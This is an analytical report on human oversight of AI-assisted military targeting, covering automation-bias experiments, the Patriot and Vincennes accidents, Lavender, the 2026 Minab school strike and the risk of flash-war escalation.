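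These figures measure how often participants switched their answers, not how often they were wrong. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so relying on advice may have been sensible. They switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so it is unclear which mattered. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to test time pressure because they consider it well established that time pressure increases automation bias.

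In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

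The true effect of wrong advice is probably larger. The design called for about 524 easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who had already chosen the wrong answer the AI recommended could not switch to it. If both groups were as accurate as they had been in practice (77% for the cadets and 52% for the public), wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer about one time in ten, and the public about one time in three. These estimates are rough, and most of the public were guessing anyway.

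Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that undue distrust was much more common than automation bias. The same problem makes this doubtful, because a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would apparently count as having rejected correct advice.

The cadets switched more often when told that the aid had undergone extensive testing (8.5%) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' response is encouraging, but it helps only if the description is accurate. Officers who receive a new model within 30 days of its release may not know how much testing it has had, and then even well-trained officers cannot adjust their trust to match.

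Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, and they took part three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar. No lives depended on the answers in the experiment, and it covered only errors of commission, so it does not show what officers miss when the software gives no alert.

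It also made people answer before they saw any advice. An officer using Maven starts from a list that the software has drawn up and ranked, and may never form a separate opinion. Automation bias could therefore be stronger in a real targeting cell than in either aircraft experiment.

Medical research suggests that skill helps people catch a machine's errors but doesn't ensure that they will. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists were doing their own job, without an enemy or a seven-second limit. When the ratings were right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When the ratings were wrong, the inexperienced ones were correct about 20% of the time and the very experienced ones about 45%.

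Schneider worries most about young soldiers and new commanders, who may be too inexperienced to question an AI tool. They may trust all of its output, which causes accidents, or none of it, which leaves them unable to act. Schneider adds that developers design many AI agents to inspire confidence, so the agents' recommendations seem more certain than they are.

One remedy is to have the software explain its recommendations. A 2025 research review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs push users to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or take a lot of effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. In a targeting system, a sentence such as "vehicle matches launcher profile" may make an officer more confident without adding any evidence. A link to the original image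 and its date would give the officer something to check.

Better software doesn't solve the problem either, because people check less when they rarely find anything wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Fewer errors may still get through overall. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and officers catch half of its errors, so 2.5% get through. If an improved model is wrong 1% of the time and officers catch only a tenth of its errors, 0.9% get through. The strikes are more accurate, although the human check has almost stopped working. But if the enemy then does something new and the model's error rate jumps back to 5% while officers still catch only a tenth, 4.5% get through, which is worse than before the improvement.

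### How much time a reviewer has

Armed forces buy targeting software largely to save time. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the Iran campaign was validating the department's approach. Stanley said a fourfold increase in Maven users and an eightfold rise in daily AI data use had helped shorten the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East. The geographer Craig Jones, quoted in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, describes the same change as squeezing "tens of thousands of hours" of human work into seconds and minutes.

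Whether this leaves time for a check depends on how many people are checking. A force that attacks 1,000 targets in 24 hours has 86 seconds for each if one team reviews them all. If twenty teams work in parallel, each target gets about 29 minutes. The same arithmetic gives very different results at other rates:

| Targets a day | One team | Twenty teams | Teams needed for 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
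| 342 (the average over the first 38 days of the Iran campaign) | 4 minutes | 84 minutes | 8 |
| 1,000 (Maven's reported capacity before language models) | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 21 |
| 5,000 (its reported capacity afterward) | 17 seconds | 6 minutes | 105 |

A headline about 1,000 targets in a day is not by itself evidence of careless review, because planners may have examined many of the targets months before a war. Reviewers then only have to confirm that nothing important has changed, which is quicker than starting from scratch but can still take a while if it requires new pictures.

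The table makes checking targets look easier than it is. Teams need sleep, so keeping twenty at work around the clock takes at least forty. Targets also arrive in bursts. If half of the 1,000 came within three hours, twenty teams would have about seven minutes for each one. And if one commander has to approve every strike personally, that commander has only 86 seconds per target, however many teams worked on it beforehand. The commander's approval is then mostly a decision to trust the teams, which is reasonable if they checked the targets properly.

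Armed forces also use the software to cut staff. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had a support staff of more than 2,000. If 20 people each work a 12-hour day on 1,000 targets, each target gets about 14 minutes of one person's time for everything from finding it to checking it. With 2,000 people, each target would get 24 hours.

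A force could use the time it saves to check targets more carefully. If software cuts the time to prepare a target from ten hours to one, officers could spend two of the nine saved hours looking for evidence that the software was wrong and still finish much sooner than before. They could also use all nine hours to prepare nine more targets. Competitive pressure favors preparing more targets, because commanders can count them every day, while the mistakes prevented by extra checks can't be counted.

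Some experts think that lengthy review is unrealistic in a large war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thinks a targeting system designed for counterinsurgency is unlikely to be useful against an opponent like China because of the pace and scale of the fighting. His point is fair for missile launchers that will move in ten minutes, but weaker for bridges and factories, which don't move.

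Commanders have the least time to check a machine's advice when an attack seems to be under way. *Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper co-written by a serving Army battalion commander, describes a hypothetical scenario in which an AI system warns that Russian tanks are crossing into NATO territory and proposes several responses. With only minutes to act, commanders could not verify the warning or consult their plans. They might simply depend on the AI, reducing their own judgment to "a procedural step". Crews of older air-defense systems have faced similar deadlines in real operations.

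### The Patriot and the Vincennes

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a radar-seeking missile, and the signal that should have identified it as friendly had probably failed. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators had a limited picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

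Less than two weeks later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The software had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, officers ordered the launchers to a ready state but did not order anyone to fire. A person was formally in charge throughout, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a mixture of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to automatic settings.

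As with drone footage, the rarity of real targets made false alarms more likely. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign and Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view, a crew that always trusted the label would eventually fire at one.

The USS Vincennes is the usual example of people making an error when the machine's data were correct. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members reported that it was descending toward them and sending a code that Iranian fighters used. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after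 learning of a possible threat.

Navy investigators found that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had misread the data to fit that expectation. The screens did not help, because they showed the airliner's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive numbers in their heads. Kahn and colleagues treat the crew's error as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected its output. That probably goes too far, because misreading a machine is different from distrusting it.

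A rule to trust the machine would probably have saved the airliner but would not have saved the Tornado, while a rule to distrust it might have saved only the Tornado. In both cases, people needed a second source and a little more time to consult it. For the Vincennes, that source was the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, who had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

Patriot and Aegis did a narrow job by following rules that engineers had written. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that developers train newer systems instead of programming them, and that nobody can reliably predict how these systems will behave outside their training conditions. It adds that armed forces may use them in cities and ground combat, far beyond the limited air-defense role. Investigators could trace the Tornado's misclassification to particular criteria in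 the Patriot's software. When a trained model makes a mistake, crews and investigators will usually find it harder to learn why, and so harder to recognize the next one.

### What Lavender's reviewers could have caught

Lavender, the Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as likely militants, is the best-known recent case. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that their reviews took 20 seconds, which they used mainly to confirm that the person marked was a man. Responsible Statecraft later described "a few seconds of rubber-stamping", which understates the time the officers reported.

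If the officers' account is right, what they checked matters as much as how long they took. They said Lavender sometimes marked men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. A check that the target is male catches none of these errors, however long an officer spends on it. Just Security, a US law and policy forum, cites reports that operators often treated the system's recommendations as if they were human decisions, and warns that officers who defer to AI may gradually lose the skill to question it.

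The Israeli military disputes the officers' account, and Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". They use a December 2024 Washington Post investigation to argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. That would shift the blame from the reviewers to the people who set the rules. But both explanations could be true, because a commander who accepts a 10% error rate has little reason to require long reviews. The officers spoke anonymously, and neither side has published logs showing how long reviewers spent on a name or how often they rejected one.

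A shortage of staff probably did not make longer reviews impossible. Five officers spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 41 hours of work apiece. Spending half an hour on each name would take 18,500 hours, or about a month for 100 officers working six hours a day. An army at war might find it hard to spare that many officers, but the length of each review was a choice about priorities that the software did not require.

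### Compared with people alone

People make serious targeting errors without AI. In August 2021, US forces in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, decided that its driver was planning a bombing, and killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children, in a drone strike. The driver worked for an American aid group. The Air Force's inspector general found that confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one already believes, had contributed. The analysts made this error despite having hours to watch the car, so time alone does not make a human check effective.

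Software might have done better. It doesn't get tired, and Schneider notes that AI may reduce errors that come from fear, anger and fatigue. Supporters of military AI also argue that it can make commanders more aware of what is happening and reduce their mental load, according to *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* from the Canadian think tank CIGI. A model could also help the reviewer by searching for evidence against a target after officers have chosen it, such as children in the video or an old date on the target record.

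Research outside the military gives this case some support. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better by itself, the person or the AI. Adding a person tended to help when the person was better at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. A human reviewer is therefore most useful where people still outperform the software, as they did when Maven was used to find tanks in snow.

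A fair test would compare people working alone, the software alone, and people using the software, on the same targets and with the same time to decide. It should include difficult cases, because software can look accurate if officers use it mainly for easy ones. Someone who doesn't know which group made each decision should judge the results. The test should count missed targets as well as wrong ones, since a force could avoid wrong targets by never attacking.

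Armed forces would need to compare the total number of errors as well as the error rate. Suppose a force without AI carries out 100 strikes a week and gets 10% wrong, which is 10 errors. With AI, it gets only 5% wrong but carries out 300 strikes, which is 15 errors. The error rate has halved, but the number of errors has risen by 50%. Which matters more depends on what the extra 200 strikes achieved and whether they shortened the war.

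Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a targeting system in use. The soldiers who beat Maven at identifying tanks probably took a different test, and the West Point experiment did not involve a real AI. AI may well already reduce errors per strike in some tasks. That would be a good reason to use it, but the officer's approval counts as a safeguard only if the officer also catches some of the software's errors.

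### The September 2026 hearing

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Their testimony followed a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that had raised the question of who checks targets.

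This was most likely the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives that can hold hearings but cannot write laws. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics center at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or a company that builds targeting software. The commission also entered +972's article on Lavender and the New York Times report on the Zaporizhzhia drone strike into the record.

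One of these organizations, Human Rights Watch, had already described a problem beyond object recognition. Its June briefing for United Nations talks, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), warned that armed forces are bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, how much force to use and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. An officer might carefully confirm that an object is a missile launcher but accept without checking the software's estimate that nobody lives next door, even though the attack's lawfulness depends on both.

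Hegseth and the witnesses may both be right, since a person can make every decision and still miss most of the errors. Lawmakers who want to know how often that happens could ask the Pentagon how long officers spent on each target in Iran, what they looked at besides Maven's display, and how many recommendations they rejected.

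## The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 100 children. The attack fits the definition of a consequential error. Military experts say officers would have taken the building off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).

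The strike is difficult to use as evidence against military AI, though critics soon cited it. The building was stationary and undisguised, and the United States chose when to start the war. The software was also not new. Maven dated from 2017, and Claude had been part of it for more than a year. The strike is therefore better evidence about whether people catch errors under pressure than about whether early fielding cuts testing.

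### The pace of the campaign

US forces hit an average of 342 targets a day over the first 38 days, but the pace was much faster at the start. Maven, which included Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. By March 11, the twelfth day, US forces had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day. Over the next 26 days the rate fell to about 290. By then, Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes of its own on 3,400 targets.

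The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites in preparation, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and it is unclear whether the school was one of them.

Reports differ on what the software did. The Post's sources said that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarizes documents, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. These accounts can all be true, because software can rank a target that people identified years earlier. But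 none of them establishes what Maven showed officers about the school. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that people always make the final decision on what to shoot.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy base, which is a lawful target. A fence was built between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images examined by The New York Times also show that watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school had its own website, according to a Military Times article that UNDEF reposted as *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*.

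The United States did not update its record of the site. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, each assigned to an agency responsible for updating it. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and wrote a note in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the entry.

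The Decoder also reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, three years after the fence and two years after a play area was visible on Google Earth. If so, even the old pictures should have raised doubts. In that case, officers probably relied on the site's existing label instead of re-examining the site.

Commanders had one more chance to catch the mistake shortly before the war. CNN reporter Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. The target-development software displayed these warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), but commanders still approved the strikes.

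The provincial governor said the missile hit at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Abdollah Karyanipak, a father who had come to collect his sons, aged 7 and 8, gave a later time. He told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was standing at the front door when the school exploded. Both boys died. He remembered three or four blasts, and a video from the scene shows at least four plumes of smoke. A local media organization with government ties was present at the interview.

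Death tolls also differ. Iranian officials cited by The New York Times said at least 175 people died, most of them children. Iranian state media, cited by Cohen, counted 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all. The Military Times article, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives a total of at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. In Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), NPR reported at least 165 civilians dead. The Decoder gives an estimated 120 children, and a July letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to over 150 civilians. Somebody may have confused the total with the number of children, since 168 appears as each in different accounts. Most of the higher figures come from one side of the war, but none of the counts is below 100.

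### What is known about the inquiry

As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had not released its investigation, so even the official findings were known only through people who had seen or heard about them. Some claims about the strike have much better support than others:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The United States hit the school by mistake while attacking the base beside it | Preliminary findings of the military inquiry, relayed by people briefed on them; video and satellite images support it |
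| Central Command set the coordinates using old DIA data that labeled the building a military target | Preliminary findings, relayed in the same way |
| An analyst's 2019 note never reached the target database | The Los Angeles Times, on what investigators uncovered |
| Commanders bypassed warnings to re-check old intelligence | Three anonymous sources who spoke to CNN |
| The target list identified the building as a factory | One anonymous source who spoke to The Washington Post |
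| New technology was unlikely to be the cause | Anonymous officials who spoke to The New York Times in March |
| The building came from a decades-old target list | Inference by former officials and outside analysts |
| Maven selected or ranked the building | Inference from how officers used Maven in the rest of the campaign |

The last claim is sometimes presented as a finding. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary assessment, the school was on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. The officials who spoke to The New York Times said only that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. The officials thought human error was more likely.

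A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site, according to a reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cohen reports that two stages of the standard damage review, finished within a week, pointed to the United States as responsible. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One source said the review could have run alongside the formal investigation, while a US official said the investigation was meant to replace it.

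A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command then kept the report because, the official said, the failures went back years and needed further examination. In June, senators tried to cut off Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed the report over, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on November 3 at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

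Publication may not settle every question. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike and later told Fox News that he doubted there could be "a conclusive report." The DIA's analysts also have reason to be careful, because the agency's director lost his job after they contradicted Trump's claim in 2025 that US strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities. Just Security found in research on military investigations that signals from commanders can affect what investigators examine and conclude.

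### An ordinary intelligence failure

Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, a US airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its workforce was "spread thin."

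The DIA seems to have had the same trouble. The New York Times reports that the agency had paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

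The kind of target also suggests that people chose it. Albergotti's sources describe the Minab compound as a "deliberate" target, meaning that analysts chose it in advance and military lawyers reviewed it. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the blogger dolos guesses that planners marked an aim point on the building for an old contingency plan, before it became a school. These informed guesses agree, but none of these people claims to have seen the site's entry.

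This explanation accounts well for the wrong label, but less well for why nobody corrected it before the missile was launched, even though the software was warning that the data were old. It also doesn't establish what Maven did with the entry. If Maven pulled the building from the database and placed it near the top of the first day's list, AI contributed to the attack even though a person had written the label.

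The date the building was added to the strike list and Maven's log of its recommendations could settle whether AI played a part in selecting the building. If planners picked it years earlier and Maven only displayed their choice, AI probably made no difference to the selection. If Maven proposed it in February 2026 from a list of thousands of dormant entries, the claim that AI played no part would be wrong.

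### Checks that speed pushed aside

CNN reported the best evidence that haste mattered. Two of its sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike. Three people familiar with US vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the campaign's speed and scale. Another said the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working at Central Command.

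US doctrine makes "target vetting," a check of the intelligence behind a target, optional, so it was easy to skip. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command skipped it. Wyoming Public Media reported that Hegseth had also drastically shrunk the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires.

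Speed cannot explain the wrong entry itself, which analysts had about ten years to correct, mostly in peacetime. It is also not clear that commanders were short of time. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), some two dozen Democratic senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. If re-checking a target takes half an hour, ten analysts working ten hours a day could re-check 1,000 targets in five days. Some targets would take much longer, such as those with no recent image or those on which two agencies disagreed. But a current picture of a building with pink and blue walls and a sports field would probably have been enough to stop this strike. If CNN's sources are right, commanders probably had time for that check and chose not to do it.

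AI may still have encouraged that choice. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that it amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers make judgments. A command that can prepare 1,000 targets for the first day has a reason to attack all of them, and each one needs checking. But Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy was a top target, so a slower campaign might also have bombed the Minab base in the first days, using the same coordinates. Fewer targets would have helped only if officers had used the extra time to check each one.

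Even if haste was the deciding factor, it came from the push to open a war with a long list of targets. Nobody has reported that commanders skipped the check because they feared a rival's AI. The strike therefore supports the claim that people miss errors when they hurry, but it is weak evidence that competition between states to field AI caused the hurry.

It would help to know how many other entries carried the same warning and how many of them officers re-checked. If they re-checked most of the old entries and skipped a few to meet a deadline, haste is the likely cause. If nearly every entry carried a warning, officers may have stopped paying attention to the warnings months before the war, and more time might not have helped. The results of the re-checks would also show how useful the check was. For example, if officers re-checked 500 entries and removed ten, about 2% of the entries they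 skipped were probably wrong too.

### Whether better-connected AI would have caught it

Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. Even an internet search could have been enough, since the school appeared in Iranian business listings. The US military already has software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel and is good at finding changes such as a new wall. But according to Albergotti's sources, reviewers usually send a target for this comparison only if they have already noticed something odd.

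Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for people to review. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is attractive. Suppose that 130 of 13,000 listed sites have become schools, clinics or other protected places, and that a program flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would produce 117 correct flags and about 640 false ones, so only 15% would be right. That would be terrible for a program that chooses targets, but it is workable for one that only flags entries for review. If each flag takes an analyst half an hour to check, checking them all would take about 380 hours. The program would still miss 13 protected sites.

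But the United States already had much of what such a program would provide, including the analyst's note and the alerts about old data. Connecting the note to the target database would have taken ordinary software engineering, not AI. Commanders who bypassed the automatic alerts might also have bypassed an AI checker's flags if those only appeared on a screen. The checker would be more likely to prevent such a strike if each flag blocked approval until a named officer had resolved it.

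AI might also repeat the error. A language model that summarizes a database entry reading "naval facility" may well repeat the label in confident prose. Maven already combined many data sources, yet the school remained a target. Shanahan told The Washington Post that supplying a model with current and accurate data has been the biggest challenge since Maven's early days.

Albergotti wrote in March that the early speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong," which was premature because investigators were still working. But the idea that AI could have prevented the strike can be tested. Engineers could take the data available on February 27, 2026, mix the Minab building with several hundred other sites, some correctly labeled and some not, and see which ones a system flags. They would have to use a model trained before the strike, because a newer one's training data may include news about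 Minab.

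## How one error can spread or escalate

As far as anyone has reported, the error behind the Minab strike affected one building. An error can do far more damage if many copies of a system repeat it, if opposing systems react to it faster than people can step in, or if leaders in a crisis mistake it for an attack.

### Copies of a system share its faults

Suppose 1,000 analysts each make one decision about a target, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. They will make about 10 mistakes, and the chance of more than 20 is well below 1%. Suppose instead that one program makes all 1,000 decisions and has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes them all wrong. The average is still 10 mistakes, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000.

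Most real faults lie between these extremes. Let *ρ* be the correlation between errors in any two decisions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the decisions always fail together. With *n* decisions and an error rate of *p*, the standard deviation (roughly, how far the number of mistakes tends to stray from the average) is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

In the example, this is about 3 mistakes when *ρ* is 0, 32 when *ρ* is 0.1, and 99 when *ρ* is 1. Even a weak correlation therefore makes days with very many mistakes much more likely, but a test that measures only the error rate gives 1% in all three cases.

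Patriot missile batteries shared a software fault in the 1991 Gulf War. A rounding error in a battery's clock grew the longer the battery ran. After about 100 hours, the clock was off by a third of a second, and the radar searched for incoming missiles more than 600 meters from the right place. On February 25, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. A second battery running the same software for as long would have given no protection.

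Shared faults can be easier to correct than independent errors, because a single report can lead to a correction for every copy. If a force checks the results after 50 decisions and stops when it finds the fault, it makes 50 wrong decisions instead of 1,000, and the average number of mistakes falls from 10 to 0.5. But the correction has to arrive in time. Israeli users had warned about the Patriot's clock two weeks before the Dhahran attack, and the new software reached the battery the day after the attack. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, a fault that nobody noticed for three days could affect about 1,000 targets.

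Frequent updates create more chances for the same fault to appear in many systems. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it within 80 minutes.

People share faults as well, since every officer who relied on the old database entry for the Minab school made the same mistake. A force can reduce shared faults by using models from several companies, provided they fail on different cases. There is some evidence that today's models differ. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), models from six companies played the same crisis games, and their choices agreed at 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score measures agreement about what to do, however, and the models might still all misread the same decoy.

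### When machines react to machines

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares was down more than 9% at one point, and most of the fall came within minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law cites this "flash crash", which briefly wiped out about $1 trillion, as a warning of a possible "flash war".

US regulators later found that a trader at a mutual fund company had started a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures, which are contracts tied to the level of a share index. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The exchange then paused trading in the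 contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

Each program did roughly what its designers intended, but together they caused the damage. People made the crash worse by selling as prices fell.

Suppose each side answers the other's last move with one *r* times as strong. The exchange dies down if *r* is 0.8, but if *r* is 1.2, the moves are more than ten times as strong after 13 replies. Faster machines do not change *r*, but they leave less time to intervene. Thirteen replies take about half a day if each takes an hour, which is long enough for leaders to call each other, but only 13 seconds if each takes a second.

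According to CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), friendly fire, civilian deaths and poor judgment are routine in military operations, and if machines control the response, such an incident could grow into a catastrophe before anyone can intervene. Competitive pressure makes this more likely, because a commander may hand over control only to keep up. Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad."

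CNAS also points out that soldiers can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and depart from it when circumstances change. Its 2021 judgment that no AI could understand such guidance is out of date for frontier models, which can explain the order well. But the small computer on a cheap drone cannot run a frontier model, and without a radio link the drone cannot use one remotely. A commander who sends such a drone into a disputed area has to decide in advance how it will react.

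### Where the comparison with markets fails

A runaway spiral is less likely in war than in trading. A sell order costs almost nothing and arrives in a fraction of a second, while a missile takes minutes and a ship takes days, and both sides can run out of ammunition. Trading programs were also allowed to trade with each other, but few weapons, apart from defensive systems such as Patriot, are allowed to fire at another country's forces without a person's approval. A flash war is most plausible with cyberattacks, jamming and drone swarms, which come closer to the market's speed.

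Other differences make war more dangerous. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, as it did in 2010, but no authority can pause both sides of a battle, and a state that pauses its own weapons may lose them. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, whereas the damage from a strike can't be reversed.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges that there is no central authority and suggests that states agree by treaty to build automatic "circuit breakers" into their systems. These would limit attacks when some measure of escalation, such as the number of combatants or the spread of the fighting, passed a threshold. An aggressor might then take what it wanted while staying just under the threshold. No flash war has happened, and the comparison mainly shows that conflict can spiral even when no program is faulty.

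### Can a careful organization prevent such accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next with no slack. Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a control panel light indicated only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. Operators thought the valve was shut, misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow also warned that safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds complexity.

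Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, drew a more hopeful conclusion from studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. Carriers land jets on a moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs, yet have few disasters. They credited constant training, backup for critical tasks, honest reporting of mistakes and a rule that even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The researchers called such groups high-reliability organizations.

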